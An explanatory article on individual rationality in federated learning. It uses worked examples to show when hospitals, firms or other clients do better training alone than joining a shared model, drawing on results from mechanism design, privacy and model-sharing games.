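# Individual rationality in federated learning: when clients do better training alone than joining a shared model

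## What is federated learning, and what does individual rationality ask of it?

Federated learning lets several data holders train a machine-learning model together without sharing their raw data. Each holder, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the copies into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the basic method, with mobile phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Data is also scattered in medicine, where the total number of patients may be large but their records sit in many separate health systems that cannot easily pool them (Boutros, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*).

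Suppose a hospital has used its own records to build a usable model that flags patients at high risk of heart failure. Other hospitals invite it to join a federation, which might resemble DataTools4Heart, a cardiology platform. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reports that seven European hospitals were testing the platform on real clinical data in September 2026. Joining takes staff time, computing and legal review, and it may expose information about the hospital's patients or help a competitor. If the hospital declines, it can keep using its existing model. Economists call this alternative the outside option. Joining is individually rational if it leaves the hospital at least as well off as the outside option would, after counting all expenses, risks and payments.

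Because of how federated training works, the shared model may well be less accurate for a given client than a model that client would train alone. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), lists as an open question whether anyone can guarantee that the shared model will be at least as accurate.

### One round of federated averaging

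The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2016. It runs in rounds, often hundreds, and each round goes as follows.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters).
2. Each chosen client adjusts the parameters to its own data. It takes a small batch of records, works out which small change would reduce the prediction error on that batch, makes the change and moves on to the next batch. It may go through all its data several times.
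3. The client sends the adjusted parameters to the server. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the parameters it has received, weighting each client by its number of records. The result is the new shared model.

If three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, their models enter the average with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

If every client takes part and makes a single adjustment using all its data, averaging their parameters gives exactly the model that one such step on the pooled data would have produced. With many local adjustments per round, the match is no longer exact, but clients and server need to communicate far less often. McMahan and colleagues tested averaging by training two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two models was very poor when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from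 the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model. Federated averaging relies on this shared starting point, since all the clients in a round start from the model that the server has just sent.

In symbols, the method tries to find the parameters w that minimise

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w)

where nₖ is the number of records that client k holds, n is the total across all clients, and Fₖ(w) is the average loss on client k's records (the loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse). Only the weighted sum matters to the algorithm. A rise in one client's loss is acceptable whenever the others' losses fall by enough to offset it, and there is no condition anywhere that compares Fₖ(w) with what client k could achieve alone.

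Suppose the model is a single number, the predicted length of a hospital stay, and the loss is the squared error. A large hospital has 9,000 patients who stay 10 days on average, and a small one has 1,000 patients who stay 20. The weighted loss is lowest at a prediction of 11 days, which is one day off the large hospital's average and nine days off the small one's. The small hospital should therefore keep its own figure of 20, even though training worked correctly. The answer could change if the small hospital had only five patients, since an average over five people might easily be off by more than nine days. A client with little data has more reason to accept a shared model that fits it imperfectly.

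Real models show the same pattern. In *Incentivizing Inclusive Contributions in Model Sharing Markets*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge the sentiment of financial text, with six clients, two for each of three datasets. Compared with local training, federated averaging raised accuracy on NWGI from 43.2% to 52.3%, left TFNS almost unchanged (80.6% to 81.3%), and lowered accuracy on FIQA from 84.0% to 78.2%. The average across the three datasets rose by about 1.3 points, so federated averaging would have looked like a success if only the average had been reported. The clients with FIQA data would have had good reason to hesitate, though the size of their loss is uncertain because the local FIQA result has a spread of about six points either way, as large as the drop itself.

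### Heterogeneity and personalised models

The small hospital in the toy case loses because its patients differ from everyone else's. Researchers call such differences between clients' data heterogeneity, and Avent and colleagues distinguish several kinds. The inputs may differ, as when people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths. The frequency of the answers may differ. Kangaroos, for example, rarely appear in photographs taken outside Australia or zoos. The same answer may go with different inputs, because a parked car in winter is covered in snow only in some places. The same input may also call for different answers, because two people would finish the same sentence in different ways. Some clients also have far more data than others.

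Some of these differences harm the shared model more than others. One model can in principle serve every client if only the inputs vary and the right answer for a given input is the same everywhere. But if the right answer for the same input differs between clients, no single model can satisfy them all, however much data they bring. In an extreme case, all of a client's records have the same label. A model that always predicts that label is perfect for this client and easy to build locally, while a good shared model may be very hard to find.

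Practitioners often think of heterogeneity more simply, as clients having different amounts of data. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of federations between organisations. One described how CT scans differ between hospitals, even in how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye. But about as many discussions treated the amount of data as the main difference, and few interviewees worried explicitly about how heterogeneity affects the model's quality.

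Personalised federated learning responds to heterogeneity by giving each client its own model, which draws on the other clients' data but fits its own. In the simplest version, fine-tuning, the federation trains a shared model as before, and each client then trains it a little further on local data. Other methods blend the shared model with a local one, or group similar clients and train one model per group. Personalisation should make it less common for clients to lose by joining, but it does not by itself rule this out. Avent and colleagues also asked, as an open question, whether any such method could be guaranteed to match both the shared model and the local one. They cited evidence that training a shared model for the best overall performance can make it harder to personalise afterwards.

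### Why a hospital can refuse and a phone hardly does

Federated learning takes two main forms. In *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) describe cross-device federated learning as running on up to millions of phones and similar devices, and cross-silo federated learning as linking organisations, usually fewer than a hundred. The cross-device form is more established. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) point to production systems at Google, Apple and Meta in *Federated Learning in Practice*.

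Phone owners have little reason to consider whether to join. Training runs only while the phone is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so the owner notices nothing. Each phone will probably help train any one model only once. It holds little data, and its owner has no other model to compare with the shared one. The company running the system usually tests the finished model on some phones and then releases it to all of them, including those that did no training. An owner who opted out would therefore save almost nothing and still receive the same model.

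*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual assumption of passive clients does not hold for organisations. Hospitals and companies pay for computing, networking, compliance and infrastructure. They also have enough data to train their own models, and they can test them against the shared model on records held back from training. A hospital whose own model performs better has a reason to leave and a model to use instead.

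Kuo and colleagues found that organisations need persuading to join a federation. One researcher they interviewed summed up the typical reaction as "Why should I use your system?", given that existing tools already work. Clients were generally open to the idea that a federation could beat local training, but their decision-makers wanted to see a proof of concept. The interviews also showed that clients with the least or the poorest data tend to gain most from a shared model, so those with plenty of good data, whom the federation most wants, have the weakest reason to join. In industries where data is a competitive advantage, a large client that joins may also strengthen its rivals. Federations tend to form among organisations of similar size, under legal contracts, and members negotiate their concerns case by case. Clients and platforms were not actively considering the formal incentive schemes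 that researchers have designed.

### Some terms from economics

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and, often, a set of payments. In a federation, each client might report how much data it has and its cost of taking part, and the outcome would be which clients train together and which model each receives. The designer needs these reports because clients know things about themselves that nobody else does. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* defines a participant's utility, when payments are involved, as the value it places on the outcome minus what it pays. Social welfare is the sum of all participants' utilities.

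Individual rationality then requires that each participant's utility be at least as high as its outside option. Textbooks often set the outside option to zero, which is reasonable for a bidder who walks away from an auction but would be a serious mistake for a hospital with a working model. Narahari (2012), in *Properties of Social Choice Functions*, allows the outside option to depend on the participant's private information. This suits federated learning better because a hospital with excellent data has a better outside option, and may be the only participant that knows this.

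A mechanism is truthful if no participant can gain by misreporting. The standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Since the winner's own bid does not set the price, bidders gain nothing by bidding less than the item is worth to them. Budget balance means the payments among participants sum to zero, so no outside sponsor has to cover a deficit and no surplus is left over.

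In general, a mechanism cannot have all of these properties and also maximize social welfare. The chapter cites Green and Laffont's theorem that no mechanism can always choose the best outcome, balance its budget exactly and make truth-telling optimal whatever the others report. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a related result, that trade between one buyer and one seller with private valuations cannot combine efficiency, a balanced budget, truthfulness and voluntary participation, even if truth-telling only has to be optimal on average. There are exceptions, such as one Narahari sets as an exercise, where each side has only two possible valuations. But a federated learning scheme that seems to offer all of these properties and maximum welfare probably rests on a restrictive assumption.

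Individual rationality differs from Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose each of two hospitals in a federation can label a batch of scans at a cost of 3, and each labelled batch is worth 2 to both hospitals. If both label, each ends up with 4 − 3 = 1, which beats an outside option of zero. But a hospital that stops labelling while the other continues gets 2. The only equilibrium is for neither to label, which leaves both with zero. So every client can be better off inside the federation and still be tempted to free-ride, benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. The problem can be worse when clients have heterogeneous data. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, study clients that each want to reach a target accuracy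 at the lowest cost to themselves, where it matters which client supplies each sample. They show that there may be no equilibrium in which clients make definite (non-random) choices, and that even the best equilibrium can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation.

Returns are diminishing when each further addition improves the result less than the one before. For example, 1,000 records might give an accuracy of 70%, 2,000 give 78% and 3,000 give 82%. Such a curve is called concave, meaning that its value halfway between two points is at least the average of its values at those points (here 78% against 76%). Diminishing returns help explain why a client with plenty of data gains little from a federation. Yashwanth and colleagues apply the same idea to the weight that a client's model gets in the server's average. More weight makes the shared model fit that client better up to a point, after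 which it reduces what the client can learn from the others.

### Before, during or after: when the guarantee holds

"No client is worse off" can mean three things, depending on what the client knows when it makes the comparison. An ex ante guarantee applies before the client knows even its own situation. An interim guarantee applies once it knows its own situation but not the others'. An ex post guarantee applies once it knows everything, including the outcome.

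Suppose a hospital has either a common or an unusual mix of patients, and its partners' patients are either similar to its own or different. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives invented figures for the hospital's gain over its outside option, after costs.

| Hospital's patient mix | Partners similar | Partners different | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | +6 | −2 | +2 |
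| Unusual | +1 | −3 | −1 |

The average gain over all four cases is +0.5, so the ex ante guarantee holds. The interim guarantee fails because a hospital that knows its patients are unusual expects to lose 1 and should decline. A hospital with a common mix should accept, but half the time it will end up 2 worse off than if it had stayed out. An ex post guarantee would require all four outcomes to be zero or more. As Narahari states, the ex post guarantee implies the interim one, and the interim guarantee implies the ex ante one, but the reverse implications do not hold.

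The ex ante version is of little use to a real hospital, which already knows a good deal about its patients when it is invited to join. The interim version might be enough to persuade it, provided its beliefs about the other members are roughly accurate. Such beliefs are hard to form when the data is heterogeneous, because the hospital cannot look at the others' records.

A disappointed hospital can go back to its own model, but this does not fully secure ex post individual rationality. It protects the hospital's accuracy, but the hospital cannot recover the money and staff time it spent, and the other members still have a model that its data helped to train. Partly for this reason, some of the researchers whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed wanted opt-out guarantees, so that a federation could remove a departing client's contribution from the model. This is feasible when the server merges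 the clients' models only once, since it can subtract the departing client's parameters. After many rounds of federated averaging, the remaining members would have to retrain from scratch.

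## How is a client's benefit from joining defined, and compared with what?

To decide whether to join, a client such as a hospital has to weigh a better model against the privacy risk and the computing bill. Researchers combine these into a single utility function, but they define it differently enough that a scheme can be individually rational under one definition and not under another.

### Gain, sharing cost and payment

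Zhang and colleagues, whose experiment with financial text appeared above, define utility in three parts. In each training round, client i's utility is

Uᵢ = Gᵢ − mᵢcᵢ − pᵢ

Gᵢ is the collaboration gain, mᵢ is the number of other clients that import client i's model in that round, cᵢ is the sharing cost that client i bears for each of them, and pᵢ is its net payment. Clients in this system do not all receive one shared model. The server decides whose models each client imports, and the client uses them to train a personalised model. The gain depends on how much data lies behind the imported models:

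Gᵢ = √(Kᵢ/Nᵢ) − √(Kᵢ/(Nᵢ + Mᵢ))

Here Nᵢ is the number of records that client i holds, and Mᵢ is the total held by the clients whose models it imports. Zhang and colleagues call Kᵢ the client's eagerness for data. Quadrupling Kᵢ doubles the gain. A client with Kᵢ = 0 gains nothing from other clients' data but may still join to sell its model.

Suppose a client has 400 records and a K of 3,600. Importing models trained on 500 further records gives it a gain of 3 − 2 = 1, and another 700 records add only 0.5. A client with the same K but 3,600 records of its own gains about 0.06 from the first 500, roughly a sixteenth as much. The formula follows the usual pattern for statistical error, which falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of records, so one can read the gain as the reduction in error multiplied by how much the client cares about it.

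The sharing cost cᵢ represents a client's reluctance to share its model, whether over privacy or fairness, and acts as a minimum price for sharing it. The payment pᵢ is negative when the client receives money. Payments sum to zero across clients, so social welfare is the total gain minus the total sharing cost. If the first client gains 1, two others import its model at a sharing cost of 0.3 each, and it also pays 0.5, its utility is 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1 and it should leave. If it receives 0.2 instead of paying, its utility is 0.6 and it should stay.

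A client with no partners has no gain (G), sharing cost or payment, so its utility (U) is zero. Individual rationality therefore means U ≥ 0 in every round. Zero is a fair threshold because G measures only the improvement over training on the client's own data alone.

### Clients as paid workers

Many other schemes also use zero as the baseline, but because they treat the client as a supplier whom the server pays. According to the survey *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025), the most common auction in this field is the reverse auction, in which clients bid the price at which they would compute a model update and the server buys from the lowest bidders. Other schemes use contracts, which the survey likens to an agreement between an employer and an employee. The server offers rewards without knowing exactly how good each client's data or hardware is.

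Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, design an auction of this kind for smart vehicles. In each round, the vehicles report how much computing a training step takes them and how good their wireless connection is. The server selects the vehicles that best balance data quality against energy use, takes a deposit from each to keep it from dropping out halfway, and pays them at the end. Payments follow the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves approach, which generalises the second-price auction by basing each participant's payment on its effect on everyone else. Tan and colleagues prove that the scheme is truthful and individually rational.

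In *JSAM* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026), the server pays clients for the privacy they give up. Each client adds random noise to its updates to achieve differential privacy, a guarantee that the output would look almost the same whether or not any single record was in the data. A higher ε means a weaker guarantee, with less noise and more exposure. Client k's utility is πₖ − cₖεₖ, where πₖ is its payment and cₖ is its cost per unit of ε. Model accuracy is part of the server's objective but not the client's utility. Individual rationality is guaranteed at the interim stage, meaning that a client who knows its own cost but not the other clients' costs has an expected utility of at least zero.

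The payment that achieves this covers the client's privacy cost and adds a bonus for honesty. Suppose the server buys one unit of ε from every client that reports a cost below 5 and nothing from the rest. The formula of Xu and colleagues then pays every seller 5. A client whose true cost is 2 makes a profit of 3, and exaggerating its cost would not raise that profit. Clients with costs above 5 sell nothing and receive nothing, so their profit is zero, which still satisfies this version of individual rationality. The optimal design often excludes the most privacy-sensitive clients in this way.

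A hospital that trains someone else's model for a fee can keep using its own model, so it loses nothing as long as the fee covers its costs. A zero threshold is reasonable in that case, but not when the client's utility also includes the full value of the shared model.

### Training alone as the outside option

Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, do count the full value of the model, and they raise the threshold to match. Their utility function is

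uᵢ = aᵢ − γᵢsᵢ + pᵢ, with aᵢ = 1 − (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ)^(−β)

The value of the model to client i, aᵢ, is 0 with no data and rises towards 1 as data is added. Client j contributes an amount of data sⱼ, and the weight wᵢⱼ measures how useful that data is to client i, whose own data has a weight of 1. The parameter β, which is at most 1, sets how fast the value rises, and γᵢ is client i's cost per unit of data. A positive payment pᵢ is money the client receives, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' sign convention.

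The outside option is the best that the client could do with only its own data:

vᵢ* = the maximum over sᵢ of [1 − (1 + sᵢ)^(−β) − γᵢsᵢ]

The IR gap is uᵢ − vᵢ*. A scheme is individually rational if every client's gap is nonnegative at every Nash equilibrium. An earlier scheme that Alkarmi and colleagues examine required only uᵢ ≥ 0. A client can always use no data and get zero, so vᵢ* is never negative and the gap test is at least as strict as the earlier one.

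It can be much stricter. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.01, and everyone's contribution is fixed. Alone, the client would use 9 units of 1,000 records each, since beyond that point more data costs more than it adds. In the federation it contributes the same 9 units. The others contribute 20 units, which are half as useful to it as its own, and the scheme charges it 0.20.

| | Training alone | In the federation |
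|---|---|---|
| Value of the model | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cost of own data | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Payment | 0 | −0.20 |
| Utility | 0.81 | 0.66 |

A utility of 0.66 passes the zero test, but the IR gap is −0.15. The other clients' data improved the model by only 0.05, so any charge above 0.05 makes joining worse than training alone. An upfront payment equal to the shortfall, here 0.15, would make the client willing to join, as Alkarmi and colleagues point out, but someone would have to fund it.

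This outside option assumes that a client that stays out gets nothing from the others' data, which is probably right for a closed federation of hospitals. But if the members later publish their model or sell it cheaply, staying out is worth more than vᵢ*, and the true IR gap is smaller than the calculated one.

### Modelled and measured gains

Both of these utility functions calculate the benefit from the amount of data, without testing a model, so utility can rise even when accuracy falls. In the financial experiment, Zhang and colleagues assign local training a utility of 0 and federated averaging an average utility of 45.9, even though federated averaging lowered accuracy on one of the three datasets. FedAMP, a personalised method, also has a utility of 45.9, but its accuracy averaged 67.7% across the three datasets, against 69.3% for local training.

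Both formulas also rule out negative transfer by assumption. More data can only raise Zhang and colleagues' gain. The same is true of aᵢ when no weight is negative, a condition that Alkarmi and colleagues require for their main results but relax in a separate analysis of harmful data. If the other clients' weight in the example were −0.25, their 20 units would cancel 5 of the client's 9, and the value of its model would fall to 0.80. The client would then have reason to leave even if the scheme charged it nothing.

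A proof about a modelled gain is available before training starts, when the hospital has to decide, but it is only as accurate as the formula behind it. Measuring the gain detects negative transfer, but it requires a trained model and records held back for testing, so the hospital gets the result after paying most of the costs. The measurement also has sampling error. If the gain is measured in accuracy, someone has to decide how much money a percentage point is worth before subtracting the computing bill.

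Alkarmi and colleagues replaced their formula with measured accuracy in one simulation. It had three clients, each with 400 images of handwritten digits spread evenly over the ten digits. Clients with such similar data are unlikely to harm one another, so the simulation provides little evidence about heterogeneous data, where the formula is most doubtful.

A federation could run a pilot study to estimate how accuracy changes with the amount of data before asking anyone to commit. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) used data from the travel site Expedia to predict which group of hotels a customer would book. They trained 20 models at each of 20 sample sizes, from 100 to 20,000 bookings, and joined the results into curves of accuracy against sample size. The curves rose throughout but were not perfectly concave,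 and one of the paper's main theorems requires concavity. Using a single curve also assumes that a record is equally useful whoever supplies it. That was reasonable for random samples from one website, but it would not be for hospitals with different patients.

### Which costs to count

When deciding whether to join, a client should count only the costs it would avoid by staying out. Local training also requires some computing, so the client should count only the additional computing and communication that many rounds of federated training require. Whether data collection counts depends on the client. A hospital that already has labelled records has no added cost, while one that must label new scans to meet the federation's requirements should count that work.

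Alkarmi and colleagues deduct the same γ per unit of data inside the federation and outside it. This is reasonable for the cost of collecting data but not for privacy risk, because a model that never leaves the hospital reveals nothing to the other members. If half of the 0.09 in the example were privacy risk, the client would avoid that half by training alone. Its outside option would then be at least 0.855 instead of 0.81, and the IR gap would widen to −0.195 or lower.

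Privacy costs also add up, since each round a client joins exposes its data again. Xu and colleagues found that the clients least sensitive about privacy may bear the highest total privacy cost, because the server selects them most often and buys the most from them.

### When can everyone gain despite the privacy cost?

Sending updates instead of records reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because an attacker can often reconstruct sensitive information from the updates. Adding noise helps, but it makes the shared model less accurate, possibly so much that nobody gains from it. In *Provable Mutual Benefits from Federated Learning in Privacy-Sensitive Domains*, Tsoy, Mihalkova and colleagues (2024) ask when some level of noise leaves every client better off.

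They give each client the utility

uᵢ = −leakᵢ² − λᵢ errᵢ²

where errᵢ is the error of the model that the client ends up with, leakᵢ is how much its messages reveal, and λᵢ is the weight it puts on accuracy. Training alone leaks nothing, so the outside option is −λᵢ times the squared error of the local model. A protocol is mutually beneficial if every client does at least as well as that. There are no payments, and better accuracy has to make up for the lost privacy.

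Their simplest case is a group of clients that all want to estimate the same average, such as the mean of some measurement. Each sends its own average plus noise. Tsoy and colleagues prove that a mutually beneficial protocol exists exactly when

Σᵢ ζᵢ > 1, where ζᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ²ρ²)

Here ρ is the precision of a client's own estimate (its number of observations divided by their variance), and κ is how much a message leaks at a given level of noise. ζᵢ is near 1 for a client that cares mainly about accuracy and near 0 for one that cares mainly about privacy. If all clients are alike and κ²ρ² is four times λ, each ζ is 1/5, and at least six clients are then needed.

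The condition is easiest to understand when the noise is very heavy, so that each message carries very little information, b. Sending a message reduces a client's benefit by about κ²b, and receiving one from each of the other N − 1 clients increases it by about (N − 1)λb/ρ². The b cancels, so each client gains if (N − 1)λ > κ²ρ², which is the same condition applied to identical clients. A federation can therefore be too small to benefit its clients at any noise level.

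When clients' preferences differ, those with a lower ζ can add more noise than the rest. In simulations with five clients and randomly drawn preferences, setting each client's noise this way gave a more accurate shared estimate than using the same noise for everyone, especially when the clients cared little about accuracy.

Tsoy and colleagues extend the result to training models with a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A mutually beneficial protocol exists if Σᵢ ψᵢ/(ψᵢ + 2) ≥ 2, where ψᵢ rises with the weight on accuracy and is inversely proportional to the number of parameters. For identical clients with a small ψ, their conditions require about 4/ψ clients, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many clients, other things being equal. The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

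They also prove, for quite general utility functions, that some common level of noise benefits every client once there are enough clients. The proof assumes that each client's error shrinks to zero as the federation grows, which makes sense if all the clients want the same answer. That assumption is false for the small hospital in the earlier length-of-stay example, and adding more hospitals like the large one would increase its error.

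Another assumption is that enough noise can reduce a client's leakage to zero. Tsoy and colleagues also try measuring leakage by how well someone could reconstruct a client's records from all the clients' messages. Even if a client sends pure noise, the other clients' messages make its records easier to reconstruct by revealing the average around which those records lie. Under this measure, identical clients that put too little weight on accuracy should not collaborate, however many there are.

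A hospital would struggle to apply these conditions directly. They use theoretical bounds on error and leakage, which are often loose or unavailable for large models, and they require each client to know its own λ.

### Helping a competitor

A company that joins a federation with its rivals may get a better model and still earn less. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) gives the example of a few taxi firms in one city, each using trip data to schedule its drivers. More data lowers a firm's costs, but sharing lowers its rivals' costs too. The paper assumes that firms share data only if they expect sharing to raise their profits.

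With two firms that choose how much service to supply, pooling all their data pays for a firm if

(2 − θ) × (its own cost saving) > θ × (the cost advantage it gives up)

where θ measures how similar the two services are, with 1 meaning identical. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the avoidable part of a firm's costs is 1/n, where n is its data in thousands of trips. A firm with 6,000 trips whose rival has 4,000 compares 1.2 × 0.067 = 0.080 with 0.8 × 0.083 = 0.067, and should share. With 7,000 trips against 3,000 it compares 0.051 with 0.152, and should refuse, even though pooling would still improve its model. A measured gain in accuracy would have pointed to the wrong decision.

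Sharing is more likely to be worthwhile if the services differ more or if the learning task is harder, since each additional record then saves more. If the firms can bargain over how much to share, the smaller one shares all its data and a much larger one shares almost none. Under Tsoy and Konstantinov's formula, a firm with ten times its rival's data and the same θ would share about 0.13% of its records. Ordinary federated averaging does not allow such a bargain because every member receives the same model.

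Colin-Mourre and colleagues study firms that compete on the quality of their predictions rather than on cost. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the probability that a customer who visits will accept its offer. They prove that there is always a data-sharing contract that leaves every firm better off than if nobody shared. One such contract gives the largest firm all the data and each other firm just enough to raise its precision by the same percentage. If pooling raises the largest firm's precision from 0.40 to 0.50, a rival at 0.20 receives enough data to reach 0.25. Their relative market shares do not change, so neither takes customers from the other.

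With the Expedia curves, this contract raised profits by 8% to 68%. The gain was smallest for two firms of very unequal size with an easy task, and largest for many similar firms with a hard one. These figures are estimates based on measured accuracy and an assumed formula for how customers choose. In the model, the firms also exchange raw records through a trusted pool, which federated learning is meant to avoid, and their data differs only in quantity.

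The benchmark in these results is a market where nobody shares data. With two firms, a refusal by either one leads to that market, but with three or more, the others may still pool their data. Suppose three firms each have a precision of 0.5 and a third of the market, for a profit of 0.167 each. If two of them pool their data and reach 0.6, the third keeps 29% of the market and its profit falls to 0.147. It would then accept a contract worth 0.155, even though it would have earned 0.167 if no one had proposed a federation.

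## When does a client's own data beat the shared model in theory?

A model that a hospital trains only on its own records is fitted to the right patients, but if there are few records, chance can make the model inaccurate. This kind of error is called variance. The shared model has less variance because it is trained on many more records, but it is fitted to a mix of several hospitals' patients. The error caused by the difference between that mix and the hospital's own patients is called bias, and adding more records in the same proportions does not reduce it. Leaving aside costs and payments, a hospital or any other client gains by joining if the reduction in variance is larger than the added bias.

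### Clients with the same amount of data

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculate both effects exactly for a simple task. Each of M clients has n records and wants to estimate its own true average, such as its patients' average length of stay, with the smallest expected squared error. A client's records vary around its true average with variance μ, and the true averages vary between clients with variance σ². A client knows how many records it has but not how unusual its own average is.

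Training alone gives an error of μ/n. Pooling all Mn records cuts the variance to μ/(Mn), but the shared estimate now centres on the mean of M true averages, only one of which is the client's own. The other M − 1 each have a weight of 1/M, and their scatter adds (M − 1)σ²/M² to the expected squared error. The client's own average may also be unusual, and since it has a weight of only 1/M, this adds a further (M − 1)²σ²/M². The two bias terms sum to σ²(M − 1)/M, so

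shared error = μ/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M

Subtracting this from μ/n gives the client's gain from joining:

gain = ((M − 1)/M) × (μ/n − σ²)

Joining therefore benefits a client only if n is below μ/σ². The number of clients affects the size of the gain or loss but not its sign. Tsoy and colleagues' result that a large enough federation can benefit everyone does not apply here, because the shared model's error approaches σ², not zero, as more clients join.

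Donahue and Kleinberg illustrate this with μ = 10 and σ² = 1, which puts the threshold at 10 records.

| Records per client | Error alone | Two clients together | Three clients together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Each additional partner helps when clients have 5 records each but hurts when they have 25. The same analysis applies to linear regression, with μ and σ² suitably redefined, if each client has far more records than the model has coefficients.

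### Clients with different amounts of data

When clients differ in size, the larger ones pull the shared model towards themselves. If client j has nⱼ of the N records in the federation, its expected error is

errorⱼ = μ/N + σ² × [Σ nᵢ² + (N − nⱼ)²]/N²

where the sum runs over the other clients. Donahue and Kleinberg apply this to two small clients with 5 records each and a large one with 25, keeping μ and σ² as before.

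| Arrangement | Small clients' errors | Large client's error |
|---|---|---|
| All train alone | 2 and 2 | 0.400 |
| Small clients together, large one alone | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.400 |
| One small client with the large one | 1.72 and 2 | 0.389 |
| All together | 1.55 and 1.55 | 0.408 |

Compared with training alone, the full federation clearly helps the small clients but leaves the large one slightly worse off. The large client would still gain from one small partner, whose 5 records cut its variance by 0.067 and add 0.056 of bias. A second partner cuts the variance by only another 0.048 but adds another 0.067 of bias. Each new partner reduces variance by less than the one before, while bias grows more than proportionally with the other clients' weight in the average.

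The threshold of 10 records therefore does not determine whether a client gains from pooling with partners of a different size. When only two clients pool their data, the formula implies that both gain if the average of their local errors is above σ² and both lose if it is below. The client with 25 records can gain from a partner with 5 because their local errors, 0.4 and 2, average 1.2. A client below the threshold can also lose. Pooling raises the errors of clients with 8 and 15 records because their local errors, 1.25 and 0.67, average 0.96.

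Adding the large client in the table to the pair of small clients makes all three worse off, so there is no surplus from which to pay it to join. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, prove a general version of this. A client that trains alone gains by joining an existing group exactly when joining lowers the combined error of the client and the group, with each client's error weighted by its number of records. If clients value accuracy in that proportion, payments cannot make plain averaging worthwhile for everyone when a client would otherwise refuse to join. Payments could still help if a small client valued accuracy much more than its size suggests, or if the clients used a better method than plain averaging.

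The 2021 paper also shows that larger clients are the first to refuse to join. If a client prefers local training to joining a particular group, so does every client with more records. This matches what Kuo and colleagues heard in their interviews.

### Which groups hold together

Individual rationality compares the federation only with training alone, but a client may have other partners to choose from. Donahue and Kleinberg therefore use two stricter tests from the theory of coalitions. An arrangement of clients into groups is individually stable if no single client would rather train alone or move to another group that would accept it. It is core stable if no set of clients could all do better by forming their own group. Either kind of stability implies individual rationality in terms of error, because a client could always leave to train alone.

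In the example with 5, 5 and 25 records, the only stable arrangement under either test is for the two small clients to train together and the large client to train alone. The large client would prefer to train with one small client, but each small client does better with the other small client.

More generally, if no client has more than μ/σ² records, the full federation is core stable, whatever the mix of sizes. If every client has more than that, the only core-stable arrangement is for all of them to train alone. If clients come in just two sizes, one below the threshold and one above, Donahue and Kleinberg prove that an individually stable arrangement always exists, but it may not be core stable.

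Stable arrangements may also have slightly higher total error than necessary. With clients of 1, 8 and 15 records, total error is lowest when the two smaller clients federate and the largest trains alone. But the smallest client then has an error of 2.69, which it could reduce to 2.38 by joining the largest client instead, and the largest would also gain. That move leaves the client with 8 records alone and raises total error to about 0.4% above the minimum. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that in this model any individually stable arrangement has at most nine times the minimum total error. There is no such limit for always federating everyone or never federating anyone.

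### Borrowing only part of the shared model

A client need not choose between the two models. It can average them, putting a weight w on its own model and 1 − w on the shared one. For clients of equal size, the best weight works out as

w = σ²/(σ² + μ/n)

The less data a client has, the more it relies on the shared model. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the best weight w on a client's own model is always below 1, so every client gains something in expectation by joining, and the full federation is always individually stable.

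With μ and σ² unchanged, three clients with 30 records each are well above the threshold, and plain averaging would raise their error from 0.333 to 0.778. Giving each client's local model the best weight, 0.75, lowers the error to 0.278. If a fourth client with 300 records joins, its error falls from 0.0333 to 0.0326, but the other three clients' errors rise slightly, to 0.280. No client would gain by leaving alone, but the three smaller ones would gain by leaving together, so the full federation is not core stable.

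The fourth client harms the others because it makes up 77% of the shared model. Its dataset is ten times larger, so it gives a very precise estimate of that client's own average, but that average is no more likely than any other client's to be close to theirs. Letting each client weight every other client's model separately fixes this. By Donahue and Kleinberg's formula, a client with 30 records should then put about 81% of the weight on its own model, 6% on each other client of its size and 7.5% on the large one. Its error falls to 0.269, lower than in either arrangement above, and the large client's falls to 0.0325.

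With separate weights, the full federation is core stable for any mix of sizes, because a client can give any other client a weight of zero and so achieve anything it could in a smaller group.

Both guarantees depend on choosing the right weights, which requires knowing μ and σ². In the example with three clients of 30 records each, a client that puts less than half the weight on its own model does worse than it would alone. It would choose such a weight if it estimated σ² at less than a third of its true value.

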